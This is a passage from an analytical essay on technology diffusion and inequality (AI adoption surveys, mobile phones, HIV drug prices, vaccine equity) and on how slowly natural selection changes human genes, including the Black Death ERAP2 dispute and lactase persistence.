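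Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude and so has a more obvious interest, makes the opposite claim. Its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that AI differs from earlier technologies in its "unprecedented adoption speed". The report notes that 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, while electricity took thirty years or more to reach farm households after the cities had it. Farms were among the hardest customers for an electric company to serve, because it had to string a line out to each one. So the comparison with office workers is weak evidence of how fast technologies generally spread.

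The same statistic can also make adoption look faster or slower, depending on the starting date. In 1984, 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a study of Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, places that figure fourteen years after the microprocessor, while Esposito and Zhang place it seven years after the first personal computers. Counting from the IBM PC gives three years.

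Most comparisons of this kind rely on a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), their paper on the survey, counts from each technology's first mass-market product and finds that workers have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer. An earlier version found the two equally fast. Between the versions, the late-2024 estimate of the share of employed people who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 23 to 27 percent. The new finding is not very secure, because it depends on four percentage points in one survey, though later data have strengthened it. The economists' online tracker now reports that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Counted from the first usable products, as Esposito and Zhang prefer,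 it took a little under half the time, seven years against 16.

### Current use by people and firms

The latest results from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which Walmart helped to fund, are from August 2026. They show that 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 40.5 percent of employed respondents used it for work. Both figures were higher in the second quarter of 2026, at 61.8 and 45 percent. Overall use had until then risen without a break from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to the survey's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. One lower reading may be chance, and it is too early to tell whether adoption has begun to level off.

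Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure, with 49 percent of American adults using chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Its February 2026 survey includes people aged 65 and over, only 23 percent of whom use them. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user under the old wording but not the new, so the true rise is probably somewhat larger than 16 points.

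Firms report much less AI use than people do. According to Esposito and Zhang, the Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of American businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent did in October 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share was 17 percent, rising to 24 percent by October 2026. Much of the jump from 10 to 17 percent came from the change of question, so joining the two series would exaggerate the growth.

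Business use of AI has not risen steadily on every measure. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported, using the older Census question, that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent, and had fallen sharply at the largest businesses. By contrast, FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. Paying for a product is, if anything, a stricter test than using one, so most of the gap with the Census Bureau's 24 percent is probably because the two sources cover different businesses.

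Counting workers instead of firms makes just as large a difference. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), put AI adoption in late 2025 at about 18 percent of firms, while about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In a third survey in the note, an estimated 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed.

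All three could be right. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each and a tenth has 910. If only the large firm adopts AI, and a third of its staff use it, then 10 percent of firms have adopted AI, about 30 percent of workers use it, and 91 percent of workers are at a firm that has adopted it. The surveys also ask different questions of different people. An executive may not know what the staff are doing, and some respondents may claim to use AI because it sounds modern.

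### Occasional and daily use

Many people who use AI don't use it every day. In Pew's survey, 24 percent of adults use a chatbot daily, half the number who use one at all. The difference is greater at work, where 50 percent of American employees used AI but only 13 percent used it daily, according to a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*.

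Hours of use are a better measure of intensity than the number of users. In the August 2026 survey by Bick and colleagues, workers spent 5.3 percent of all working hours using generative AI and estimated that it saved them 2.1 percent. In a 40-hour week, that is about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved, averaged over users and non-users. The savings are workers' own estimates, so they are less reliable than the count of users.

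FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of working hours in which workers used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over roughly the same period. The share of hours grew by about half and the share of workers by about two fifths, so the average weekly user probably used it slightly more.

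AI use is also spread thinly across kinds of work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but that fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. A survey of this kind would have counted the owner who replaced his steam engine with an electric motor as an adopter. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a weekly report may be at much the same stage, with the report, the meeting where it is discussed and the department that produces it all unchanged.

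Esposito and Zhang model how much the speed of AI's spread could affect employment. In their model, AI's efficiency rises by 50 percent, while existing products take time to expand their sales. If the whole gain arrives at once, paid hours fall immediately by 4.6 percent. If it spreads over seven years, roughly the pace they infer from adoption so far, the fall never exceeds about a quarter of a percent. They find no break in payrolls through early 2026, and industries more exposed to AI have not lost significantly more jobs than others. These findings fit the slower scenario, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that payrolls would look the same if AI had no effect on them.

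### Devices people already own

Generative AI ran on equipment that most American households already had, an advantage that electricity and the personal computer lacked. A household needed wires in the walls and a line in the street to get electric light, but only a web browser to use ChatGPT, whose basic version was free. The internet had some of the same advantage in the 1990s, when people could reach it through a telephone line and a computer they had bought for other purposes. Generative AI and the internet were also the two technologies that reached the 39–45 percent range within about five years of their first usable product.

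Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that generative AI spread quickly among students at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont. Fewer than 10 percent used it for academic work before spring 2023, about 39 percent did by that autumn, and 82.5 percent did in the winter of 2024–25. Only 10.6 percent of the students used it daily or almost daily. Contractor and Reyes attribute the speed partly to free access through devices students already had. They also suggest that AI combined tasks once spread over several services, such as checking grammar and explaining concepts, in a single tool.

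Contractor and Reyes contrast this pattern with the S-curves of earlier technologies, but the three figures fit an S-curve that runs from start to near-finish in about two years, which the Bass model allows. The people studied were also young and well educated and had a lot of writing to do, so the rest of the population is unlikely to adopt the technology as quickly.

Pew's survey suggests that much of the apparent acceleration in diffusion comes from inventions that arrive as software, rather than from all technologies spreading faster. In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots, just over three years after ChatGPT appeared, while 37 percent had a smartwatch, almost eleven years after Apple put its watch on sale. The comparison is rough and cannot isolate the effect of hardware, because a watch also costs money and may be less useful.

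Dating the chatbot from November 2022 leaves out the decades people spent acquiring computers, phones and internet connections. That is a fair objection to calling AI's spread unprecedented, but it gives little reason to expect the next piece of software to spread slowly, because people now have the equipment. The factories are better evidence for Premise 1, because their owners took decades to rebuild around motors they could buy in a day.

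## Whether the well-off get new technology first

Under Premise 1, technologies also follow a haves-first pattern, meaning that until nearly everybody has a technology, a larger share of the better-off than of the poor have it at any given date. Some poor people may still adopt it before some rich ones, and the wait for the poor could be five months or fifty years.

Price is the most obvious reason the well-off tend to get new technology first. Knowledge is another, because people with more schooling or better contacts tend to hear of a new technology sooner and are better placed to judge it. Many technologies also need supporting infrastructure. Even a free washing machine is little use in a house without electricity or running water. These causes are hard to separate because poverty, poor schools and missing power lines often occur together, much as poor farmers and poor corn land did in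 Griliches's data. They still have different implications, since a free technology would reach rich and poor at the same time if price were the only cause.

### Hayek's and Kurzweil's defences

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people who get new technology later benefit from richer people getting it first. In *The Common Sense of Progress*, an extract from his book *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that relatively poor Americans and Europeans could afford cars, refrigerators and air travel because richer people had bought them when they were luxuries. The early buyers in effect paid for experiments with new ways of living. He wrote that if everyone had to wait until a thing could be provided for all, in many cases that day would never come. Even a planned economy, he argued, would have to appoint some people to try new ways of living before the rest and find out which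 new things were worth developing.

Hayek expected the followers to catch up eventually, because they receive the leaders' knowledge as a free gift and firms come to earn more by serving the masses than by serving the rich. His conditions were that the steps between rich and poor be fairly continuous and that those who rise first not use political power to keep others down. He also conceded that some amenities, such as personal services, can never be available to everyone.

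This is a good account of the refrigerator. It is less convincing when applied to countries, as Hayek also did, because Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries now get new technologies sooner than they once did but lag further behind in how much they use them.

*Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014) is an exchange of letters. Joseph Ting, a medical researcher in Queensland, worried that people who could afford to enhance their bodies and minds would outlive and perhaps exploit those who could not. Kurzweil replied that only the rich can afford a technology while it does not work very well, and that it is almost free by the time it is perfected. He said the price of information technology falls by about 50 percent a year. If he is right, the poor lose little by waiting, because the rich are paying high prices for early versions that work badly.

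### Mobile phones

Kurzweil's example is the mobile phone. *Will Technology Help or Hinder the Gap Between the Haves and Have-Nots?* (Solman, 2012) reproduces a television interview, given two years before his letter to Ting, in which he said that owning one twenty years earlier had marked a person as a member of the power elite. In the letter, he said that only the rich had mobile phones fifteen years before 2014, which is about seven years later than the date he gave in the interview.

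The early history supports him. Motorola's DynaTAC 8000X, the first handheld mobile phone on general sale, cost $3,995 in 1983 and allowed about half an hour of talk per charge. But if its price had halved every year, the phone would have cost 12 cents by 1998. The 50 percent rate makes sense only for the cost of a fixed amount of computing, and phone makers used much of that saving to build better phones instead of cheaper ones.

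The best phones did not become almost free. In 2014, Kurzweil himself estimated that the world had about six billion mobile phones, of which about a billion were smartphones. Ting answered that the average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa got a much worse handset than the latest iPhone, often on a slow network with patchy coverage. Both men can be right, since cheap phones improved greatly while expensive ones stayed ahead. Kurzweil made a similar point to Solman about wealth in general, saying that the rich would keep some advantages but "the floor will be elevated". A better cheap phone is enough for someone who wants to call a relative, but a better cheap enhancement would not answer Ting's worry, because people compete for jobs and status, where the gap between the best version and the cheap one matters.

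### HIV drugs

In the same interview, Kurzweil said that health and medicine had become information technology too, so it is fair to test his claim on a medicine. From 1996, doctors in rich countries treated HIV with combinations of antiretrovirals, drugs that stop the virus from multiplying. The treatment cost about $10,000 a year. It had already made the diagnosis, once a death sentence, much more bearable for those who could pay, according to The Scientist's *As AIDS drug prices plummet for Third World, questions still abound*.

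In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply of a three-drug combination for $350 per person to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and for $600 to governments. The Advocate (2001) reported that the same combination cost $10,400 in the United States, and that virtually none of the 25.3 million Africans with HIV could obtain such drugs. Cipla could make them because Indian law allowed local firms to copy medicines patented elsewhere. Both versions contained the same drugs, so the difference in price did not reflect how well they worked.

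Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day* traces the fall in prices for poorer countries in three steps. Activists persuaded drug companies to offer charitable prices to pilot projects, which cut the yearly cost from over $15,000 in 2000 to about $1,000 in 2001. Deliberately creating a market for generic drugs, unbranded copies from competing makers, cut it to about $350 by 2003, and further intervention in that market cut it to $140 by 2005. By 2013 it was just under $100 (MSF 2013). The Global Fund (2023), which finances treatment in poorer countries, later negotiated a price below $45 for a regimen of three medicines in one pill.

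UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) gives different figures: about $14,000 in rich countries in 1990, then $1,200 in poorer countries in 2003 and under $100 there for most of the relevant combinations in 2018. The series therefore mixes a fall over time with a difference between markets. Its 2003 figure is also more than three times Open Philanthropy's.

By Open Philanthropy's figures, the price fell faster than Kurzweil's rule predicts. Halving $15,000 every year for five years gives about $470, but the price in 2005 was $140. His explanation fails, though, because the drugs worked well years before they were cheap, and the price fell mostly because of political pressure and competition. The delay was also deadly, with AIDS deaths peaking at 2.1 million in 2004 before falling to about 570,000 by 2025, according to UNAIDS figures in the Hindustan Times' *New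 HIV infections, AIDS deaths hit 30-yr low*. Even at the end of 2025, 8.9 million of the 41 million people with HIV were not receiving treatment, according to IBTimes UK's *The Science Has Done Its Part* (2026).

Hayek's defence holds up somewhat better. Sales to patients in rich countries probably helped to pay for the research, as he would have expected. But patents kept the leaders' knowledge from being the free gift he described. His argument also assumes that people who get a technology late survive the wait. Waiting ten years for a refrigerator makes life less comfortable, but many people who needed antiretrovirals in 1996 were dead by 2005.

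Lenacapavir, a newer HIV drug injected every six months to prevent infection, has followed a different course. According to The Decision Magazine, it went on sale in the United States at a list price above $28,000 a year, while makers of generics agreed to supply targeted countries for $40. The Global Fund (2025) agreed to buy the drug from its developer, Gilead, and announced that this would be the first time an HIV prevention product reached poorer countries at the same time as rich ones.

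By the end of November 2026, more than 189,000 people in nine early-adopter African countries had received a first dose of lenacapavir, and the first generic supplies had just arrived in Zambia, IBTimes UK reports. That is less than half a percent of the up to 40 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who might need preventive drugs, according to The Decision Magazine's figure. Poor countries got the drug early but have used very little of it so far.

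### Gaps that widen before they narrow

Household surveys in poorer countries often record both what families own and what health care they receive, so researchers can track how a new health measure spreads among rich and poor families. In *Explaining trends in inequities*, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) used child-health studies from Brazil to propose the inverse equity hypothesis, that new health programmes reach richer families first and so widen the gap between rich and poor. They expected the gap to narrow only later, once the rich have little left to gain and the poor get better access.

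A simple calculation helps to show why. Suppose richer and poorer families are equally numerous and follow the same S-curve, with the poorer families always four years behind. If each group takes about nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent coverage, the figures look like this:

| Year | Richer families covered | Poorer families covered | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% | 10 | 6.6 |
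| 4 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 1.1 |

In this simple model, the gap between richer and poorer families is widest when half of all families have the new measure. It then shrinks, even though the poorer families stay four years behind, so a narrowing gap is weak evidence that the delay is getting shorter. The ratio between the groups falls from the start, so a researcher who used ratios would never see inequality rise. Under the original hypothesis, ratios would also rise at first, according to the passage quoted in *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region*, but they don't in this model.

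Some of what the hypothesis predicts therefore follows from arithmetic, because coverage cannot exceed 100 percent. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* concludes that such limits cannot explain the whole pattern in real data, and suggests that the spread of innovations from the better-off to others helps explain it.

The largest test of the hypothesis, *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2017), fits it well. It used 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries between 1993 and 2015 to compare the share of births that took place in health facilities in each fifth of the population by wealth. The gap was widest where about 50 percent of births nationally took place in facilities. When national coverage was low, the richest fifth was ahead of everyone else. Once it reached 60 percent or more, the poorest fifth usually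 trailed the rest.

In Ghana, the gap between rich and poor women in health facility deliveries widened before it narrowed. Doe, Odonkor and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and inequalities in health facility deliveries among women of reproductive age*, put the gap between the richest and poorest fifths at 60.6 percentage points in 1993, 70.1 in 2003 and 25.7 in 2022. The national rate of facility delivery was about 46 percent in 2003 and 85 percent in 2022. The 1993 gap is doubtful, because the paper's percentages for the two groups that year differ by only 46.9 points, but with either figure the gap grew between 1993 and 2003.

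Peru tried to reverse the order by introducing three childhood vaccines in its poorest regions first. It started in 1998 with the vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia. Silva, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines*, checked the results using surveys of 49,023 young children. Between 2004 and 2009, a region with a poverty rate 10 points higher had Hib vaccine coverage about 3 points higher. By 2018–2022 the regional difference had disappeared, as the planners had intended.

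Richer households still had higher coverage in 2018–2022, with an estimated gap of 7 to 9 points between the top and bottom of the wealth scale for each of the three vaccines. The researchers found no sign that poorer families had higher coverage, even in the regions that received the vaccines first. But children in a cash-transfer programme for poor families, which required regular health visits, had higher coverage than other children. Price is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because the state provided the vaccines. Silva and colleagues suggest that poor families may have had worse access to clinics or been unable to take time off work.

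Other evidence is more mixed. *Does health intervention improve socioeconomic inequalities of neonatal, infant and child mortality?* reports that in the part of Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, with extra health services, the gap between rich and poor widened for newborn deaths but narrowed for later child deaths. Richer mothers had made more use of the new maternity care. Gaps also do not always close as expected. *Vaccine equity in low and middle income countries*, which pools many studies, finds that people in the poorest fifth are 27 percent less likely to be fully vaccinated than those in the richest. The difference seems to have shrunk in Ethiopia and grown in China.

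### The knowledge gap

News is cheap and reaches almost everyone, so it can help show whether the well-off still come first when price matters little. In 1970 the media researchers Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that when the mass media carry more information on a subject, people of higher social status learn it faster, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow. Everyone may learn something, but people with more schooling usually read more easily, already know more about the subject and have more acquaintances to discuss it with. Their evidence included American opinion polls from 1949 to 1965, in which the belief that people would reach the moon spread faster among the college-educated.

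A gap of this kind can close if there is little to learn, as when nearly everyone eventually hears that a vaccine exists. But people can go on getting better at using a computer for years, and those who started with an advantage may keep it long after everyone has one.

### Where the pattern breaks

The clearest exceptions are technologies that people did not have to obtain for themselves, such as chlorinated water and, in some cases, iodised salt. When Jersey City began chlorinating its water supply in 1908, rich and poor households on the same pipes got safer water at the same time, without having to buy anything or know what chlorine does. Homes without piped water gained nothing directly, so it still mattered which streets the pipes reached.

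Smallpox vaccination reached the well-off first for most of its history, but a later campaign brought it to the poorest places. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. By 1967, about 170 years later, rich countries had largely freed themselves of the disease, but it still circulated in parts of Africa, Asia and South America. The World Health Organization then began an intensified campaign in which vaccinators went to the places where cases appeared instead of waiting for patients to come to them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, ten years after the campaign began.

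Mobile money in Kenya, which spread without a government campaign, is a partial exception to the pattern of the well-off getting new technology first. In 2007, the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service that let people send money by text message and deposit or withdraw cash at local shops. People who had never had a bank account could use it, including those in poor and rural areas with few bank branches. But users needed access to a mobile phone, and richer Kenyans had got phones first.

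In all three cases, someone else had already built the system people relied on or was willing to bring it to them, so their own income and schooling mattered less. How long they waited depended mostly on when a city, a health agency or a company decided to act. The British Navy's late but abrupt adoption of citrus juice was similar.

Nuclear weapons are an exception of another kind, since no individual, however rich, has acquired one in more than eighty years. Wealth is also a poor predictor of which states have them. North Korea and Pakistan do, but Germany and Japan, though far richer, do not. Governments control the materials and restrict who may have the weapons, so falling costs have not produced anything like the usual S-curve.

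### Who uses AI, and who gets the strongest models

Rich countries still use chatbots much more than poor ones, although free access should narrow the gap. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57 and the United States 3.62, against 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was about 18 times as high in the United States as in Nigeria.

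Across countries, 1 percent more income per person went with 0.7 percent more use of Claude per person. By that relationship, a country ten times as rich per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. Appel and colleagues suggest several reasons besides price, including better internet connections, more of the office work Claude is good at, and greater awareness of the product. Their data are a sample of a million conversations with one company's chatbot, so they show how much it is used better than how many people use it, and they may not represent AI in general.

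Income explained less within the United States, where it accounted for less than half of the variation between states. Utah scored 3.78, almost as high as the District of Columbia and well above California's 2.13. Older Americans are on average wealthier than young ones but, as Pew's survey showed, much less likely to use chatbots.

Access to the most powerful AI models depends on permission as well as money. In 2026, AI companies have given selected organisations first use of the strongest models' cyber capabilities, which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. One reason is to let defenders repair the weaknesses before attackers find them. A rich person outside the chosen group cannot simply pay to join. Large and well-connected organisations are probably more likely to be chosen, so the well-off may keep some of their advantage. But the company decides how long others wait.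 Since the model already runs on its servers, the company could open the restricted capabilities to every customer in a day, or withhold them indefinitely, as governments have done with nuclear weapons.

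## Whether a brief event has changed human bodies

North and South Koreans come from one population, but people who grew up in the North after the country's division are on average several centimetres shorter. Their diets differed, and there was too little time for their genes to diverge. This is a developmental change, which conditions during growth cause without altering any gene. A genetic change is a shift in how common gene variants are in a population, and later generations inherit it. Developmental change can happen much faster than genetic change, so premise 2, that no brief event has fundamentally changed human psychology or physiology, needs a separate test for each kind of change.

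### Why genes change slowly

Suppose that people with a certain gene variant raise 5 percent more children than people without it. Geneticists call this advantage the selection coefficient, s, so here s is 0.05. If p is the variant's share of all copies of the gene, its odds are p / (1 − p), and each generation multiplies the odds by about 1 + s. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by about s:

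ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ≈ ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + s

Here p₀ is the share in one generation and p₁ is the share in the next. Going from 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) to 99 percent (odds of 99 to 1) raises the log-odds by 2 × ln 99, or 9.19. At 0.05 a generation, that takes about 184 generations, or about 5,300 years if a generation lasts 29 years.

A steady rise in log-odds produces the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. The gene variant needs 80 generations, about 2,300 years, to go from 12 to 88 percent, while the corn could do so in four years. The variant takes longer because it spreads only as people are born and die, whereas a farmer can change his seed in a season.

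A plague can kill many people quickly while making a protective gene variant only slightly more common. Suppose 40 of 100 people carry the variant, and 70 percent of carriers survive, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. That leaves 28 carriers and 36 others. The plague has killed more than a third of the population, but the carriers' share has risen only from 40 percent to 43.75 percent. Raising it from 40 to 90 percent would take about 17 such plagues.

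Stronger protection would increase a variant's share more, but only up to a limit. If a plague kills a fraction m of the population and no carriers die, the carriers' share rises from p to p / (1 − m). A plague that kills half the population can therefore at most double a variant's share among the survivors, for example from 1 percent to 2 percent. A new mutation, such as the one that some scholars propose as the origin of modern behaviour, starts even lower, with a single carrier. A variant could become nearly universal in one epidemic only if it was already common and almost entirely determined who survived.

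### The Black Death

The Black Death, the first outbreak of medieval plague in Europe, killed an estimated 30 to 50 percent of Europeans between 1347 and 1351. If any event in recorded history abruptly changed human genes, it was most likely this one. But many things besides genes affected who died. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* reports that older adults, and people of all ages who were already in poor health, were more likely to die.

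Klunk, Vilgalys and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of immune genes is associated with the Black Death*, looked for the effect in DNA from people buried in London before the plague, during it (in the East Smithfield plague cemetery, 1348–49), and in the two centuries afterwards. For comparison, they used burials from before and after the plague at five places in Denmark. Of 516 samples, 206 had enough usable DNA. The team read 356 immune genes, 496 other sites that earlier studies had linked to immune disorders, and 250 stretches of DNA that probably have no function and so should drift at random.

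They then applied three filters. A variant had to differ unusually in frequency between Londoners before and after the plague. It also had to show the opposite shift among the plague dead, since a protective variant should be rarer among victims and commoner among survivors and their descendants. Finally, the Danish burials had to show a similar change. The numbers in the original manuscript differ a good deal from those in the version that the team corrected in January 2025:

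| Stage | Manuscript, May 2022 | Corrected version, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual change in London | 245 variants | 201 variants |
| Opposite shift among the plague dead | 35 | 19 |
| Similar change in Denmark | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated selection coefficient | 0.26 to 0.4 | 0.43 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.66) |

The surviving variant lies near *ERAP2*, a gene for an enzyme that trims fragments of microbes so that immune cells can recognise them. Klunk and colleagues estimated that people with two copies of the favoured version were about 40 percent more likely to survive than people with none. They also infected immune cells from 25 living people with plague bacteria, and cells with more copies of the favoured version were better at controlling the bacteria.

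Barton, Santander and colleagues (2023), in *Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death*, reanalysed the data and rejected the statistical case. They shuffled the labels "before" and "after" at random, which should have removed any effect of the plague. In 7 percent of the shuffles, the immune genes still stood out more than in the real data. They also found that the original method biased every variant's estimated frequency toward 50 percent, especially where the DNA was poorly preserved. After they corrected this error, none of the four original variants passed the filters. One other variant did, but they calculated that an average of about 0.5 variants would pass by chance alone. A small sample produces many exaggerated changes and the filters select the most exaggerated, which would help explain the huge selection coefficient.

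In *Reply to Barton et al*, a preprint posted a few weeks later, Vilgalys, Klunk and colleagues (2023) accepted the correction to the frequencies but defended the conclusion. When they shuffled the London and Danish samples together, results as strong as the real ones appeared in both places only 0.68 percent of the time. In their reanalysis, the *ERAP2* variant also passed the stricter threshold that the critics proposed. They conceded that 206 people is a small sample and that the selection coefficient may be too high.

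The two sides published versions of this exchange in *Nature* in February 2025 but did not settle it. In *Another look at selection and the Black Death*, the anthropologist John Hawks thinks the laboratory evidence is unusually valuable because geneticists rarely have any, but he agrees that large changes in frequency can easily appear by chance in such a small sample.

Studies of other burials have given the claim little support. *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death* found no change in the diversity of the HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infection. *Urbanization and genetic homogenization in the medieval Low Countries* compared 239 earlier genomes with 46 later ones from the Belgian town of Sint-Truiden. After allowing for neighbouring variants inherited together, it found that immune genes had not changed more than expected. *Analysis of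 Genomic DNA from Medieval Plague Victims* offers evidence for selection, reporting several genetic differences between 36 people buried in a sixteenth-century mass grave in Ellwangen, Germany, and 50 of the town's present inhabitants. But four centuries separate the two groups, and many other diseases passed through Germany in that time.

The dispute matters less to premise 2 than to the history of immunity. If the *ERAP2* estimate is correct and one copy of the variant gives half the benefit of two, one generation of plague would raise the variant's share from 44 percent, its level in Britain today, to 48 percent. The three generations of selection in the team's model would raise it to about 56 percent. That would be extraordinarily fast for a human gene, but most people would have had at least one copy both before and after.

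The change also seems not to have lasted. Barton and colleagues put the variant's frequency in England at 46.6 percent between one and two thousand years ago and 43.8 percent now. The older figure comes from only 73 people and could be off by 8 percentage points either way, so it is too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall. Vilgalys and colleagues suggest that the change did not last because the variant helps during epidemics but does harm at other times, perhaps by raising the risk of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut.

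### Milk in adulthood

Lactase persistence is a clearer case of a genetic change that affects how bodies work. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, but most people, like most other mammals, stop making it after weaning. When they drink milk, the undigested sugar reaches the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing pain and diarrhoea. Some people carry a genetic variant that keeps lactase production going for life, and one copy is enough.

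*The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) reports that the lactase persistence variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* shows that it was already common there in medieval times. Today 71 to 80 percent of Germans and Austrians have it. If people pair up without regard to the variant, about half of all copies of the gene must now be the persistent kind.

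Famine and disease may help explain why people who could digest milk had more children after Europeans began keeping cows. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed, Davey-Smith and colleagues (2022) tracked milk use through about 7,000 traces of fat in pottery from more than 550 archaeological sites. Europeans had used milk widely since the Neolithic period, when farming began, but the amount they used in a given time and place poorly explained when the variant for digesting it spread. Signs of famine and of crowded settlement, where infections pass easily, explained it better. Evershed and colleagues propose that people without the variant drank milk anyway and mostly tolerated the diarrhoea it caused, but that it could kill those who were starving or already ill.

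Evidence from the Mongolian steppe also suggests that dairying alone is not enough to make lactose digestion common among adults. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, notes that people there have long relied on milk, although few of them can digest lactose as adults.

If Evershed and colleagues are right, selection may have come in bursts, with each bad year killing a few more people who lacked the variant. The change would still not be sudden, because Vilgalys and colleagues estimate that selection lasted at least 150 generations, or more than 4,000 years. Lactase persistence is deep and lasting, and most people in northern Europe have it, but its spread took far longer than the limit of one generation.

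### Ten thousand years of selection

Researchers who study one variant at a time may have overlooked one that spread faster. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) examined 9.7 million variants in DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, 10,016 of them newly reported, and 6,438 living people. For each variant, they tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict the variant's frequency, beyond what that person's ancestry already predicted. They accounted for ancestry because migrants can make a variant common in a region without any selection.

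Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly pushed a variant in one direction. Earlier searches had found 12 to 21 each. The median selection coefficient (s) was 0.86 percent. They count time in units of two generations, so a variant's log-odds change by only half of s per generation. At the median strength, a variant would need about 2,100 generations, or 62,000 years, to go from 1 to 99 percent, and one at 13 percent would gain a twentieth of a percentage point in a generation.

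Even the fastest changes were slow compared with a human life. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, rose from almost nothing to about 20 percent in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection. The variant behind blood group B rose from near zero to 10 percent in 6,000 years. The strongest selection the team measured, with s of about 11 percent, acted on a variant that now raises the risk of multiple sclerosis, in northern Europe more than 3,500 years ago. Selection that strong would raise a variant from 10 percent to 10.5 percent in one generation.

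Two of the team's results concern plague. Geneticists once thought the Black Death had made *CCR5-Δ32* more common. People with two copies of this variant are completely resistant to the main type of HIV. But the variant rose from about 2 to 8 percent between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, long before the medieval epidemic. Plague may still have caused the rise over millennia, since plague bacteria had been circulating in the region for some 5,000 years. A variant that causes iron overload was also thought to protect against plague, but it was already becoming rarer by the time of the great pandemics.

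The team also added up the small effects of many variants on a trait into a polygenic score, which predicts the trait from a person's DNA. The score for light skin changed most, by 1.8 standard deviations in ten thousand years, or about 0.005 per generation. The score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation. The score that today predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, mostly before 2,000 years ago, but Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody can tell what those variants affected in societies without writing or schools. The score for height showed no significant trend.

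These figures depend on the method. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five world regions and found 31 significant signals, so the count of 479 may partly reflect both the threshold Akbari and colleagues set and their larger sample. Two of Akbari's co-authors, Alison Barton and David Reich, also signed the critique of the Black Death study, so the two pieces of evidence against a sudden effect of plague are not from entirely separate groups. A method that looks for steady trends over thousands of years could also miss a brief surge that later reversed. None of this changes the limit on what a single epidemic can do, because that limit follows from arithmetic.

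Selection often reversed. One variant that makes tuberculosis much more dangerous rose from about 0 to 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 percent, perhaps because the disease had become more common. Akbari and colleagues infer that few selective pressures stay constant for long, because otherwise many more variants would be universal in some populations and absent from others. Most variants therefore don't undergo steady selection for the tens of thousands of years that a complete change would take.

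### A population crash 900,000 years ago

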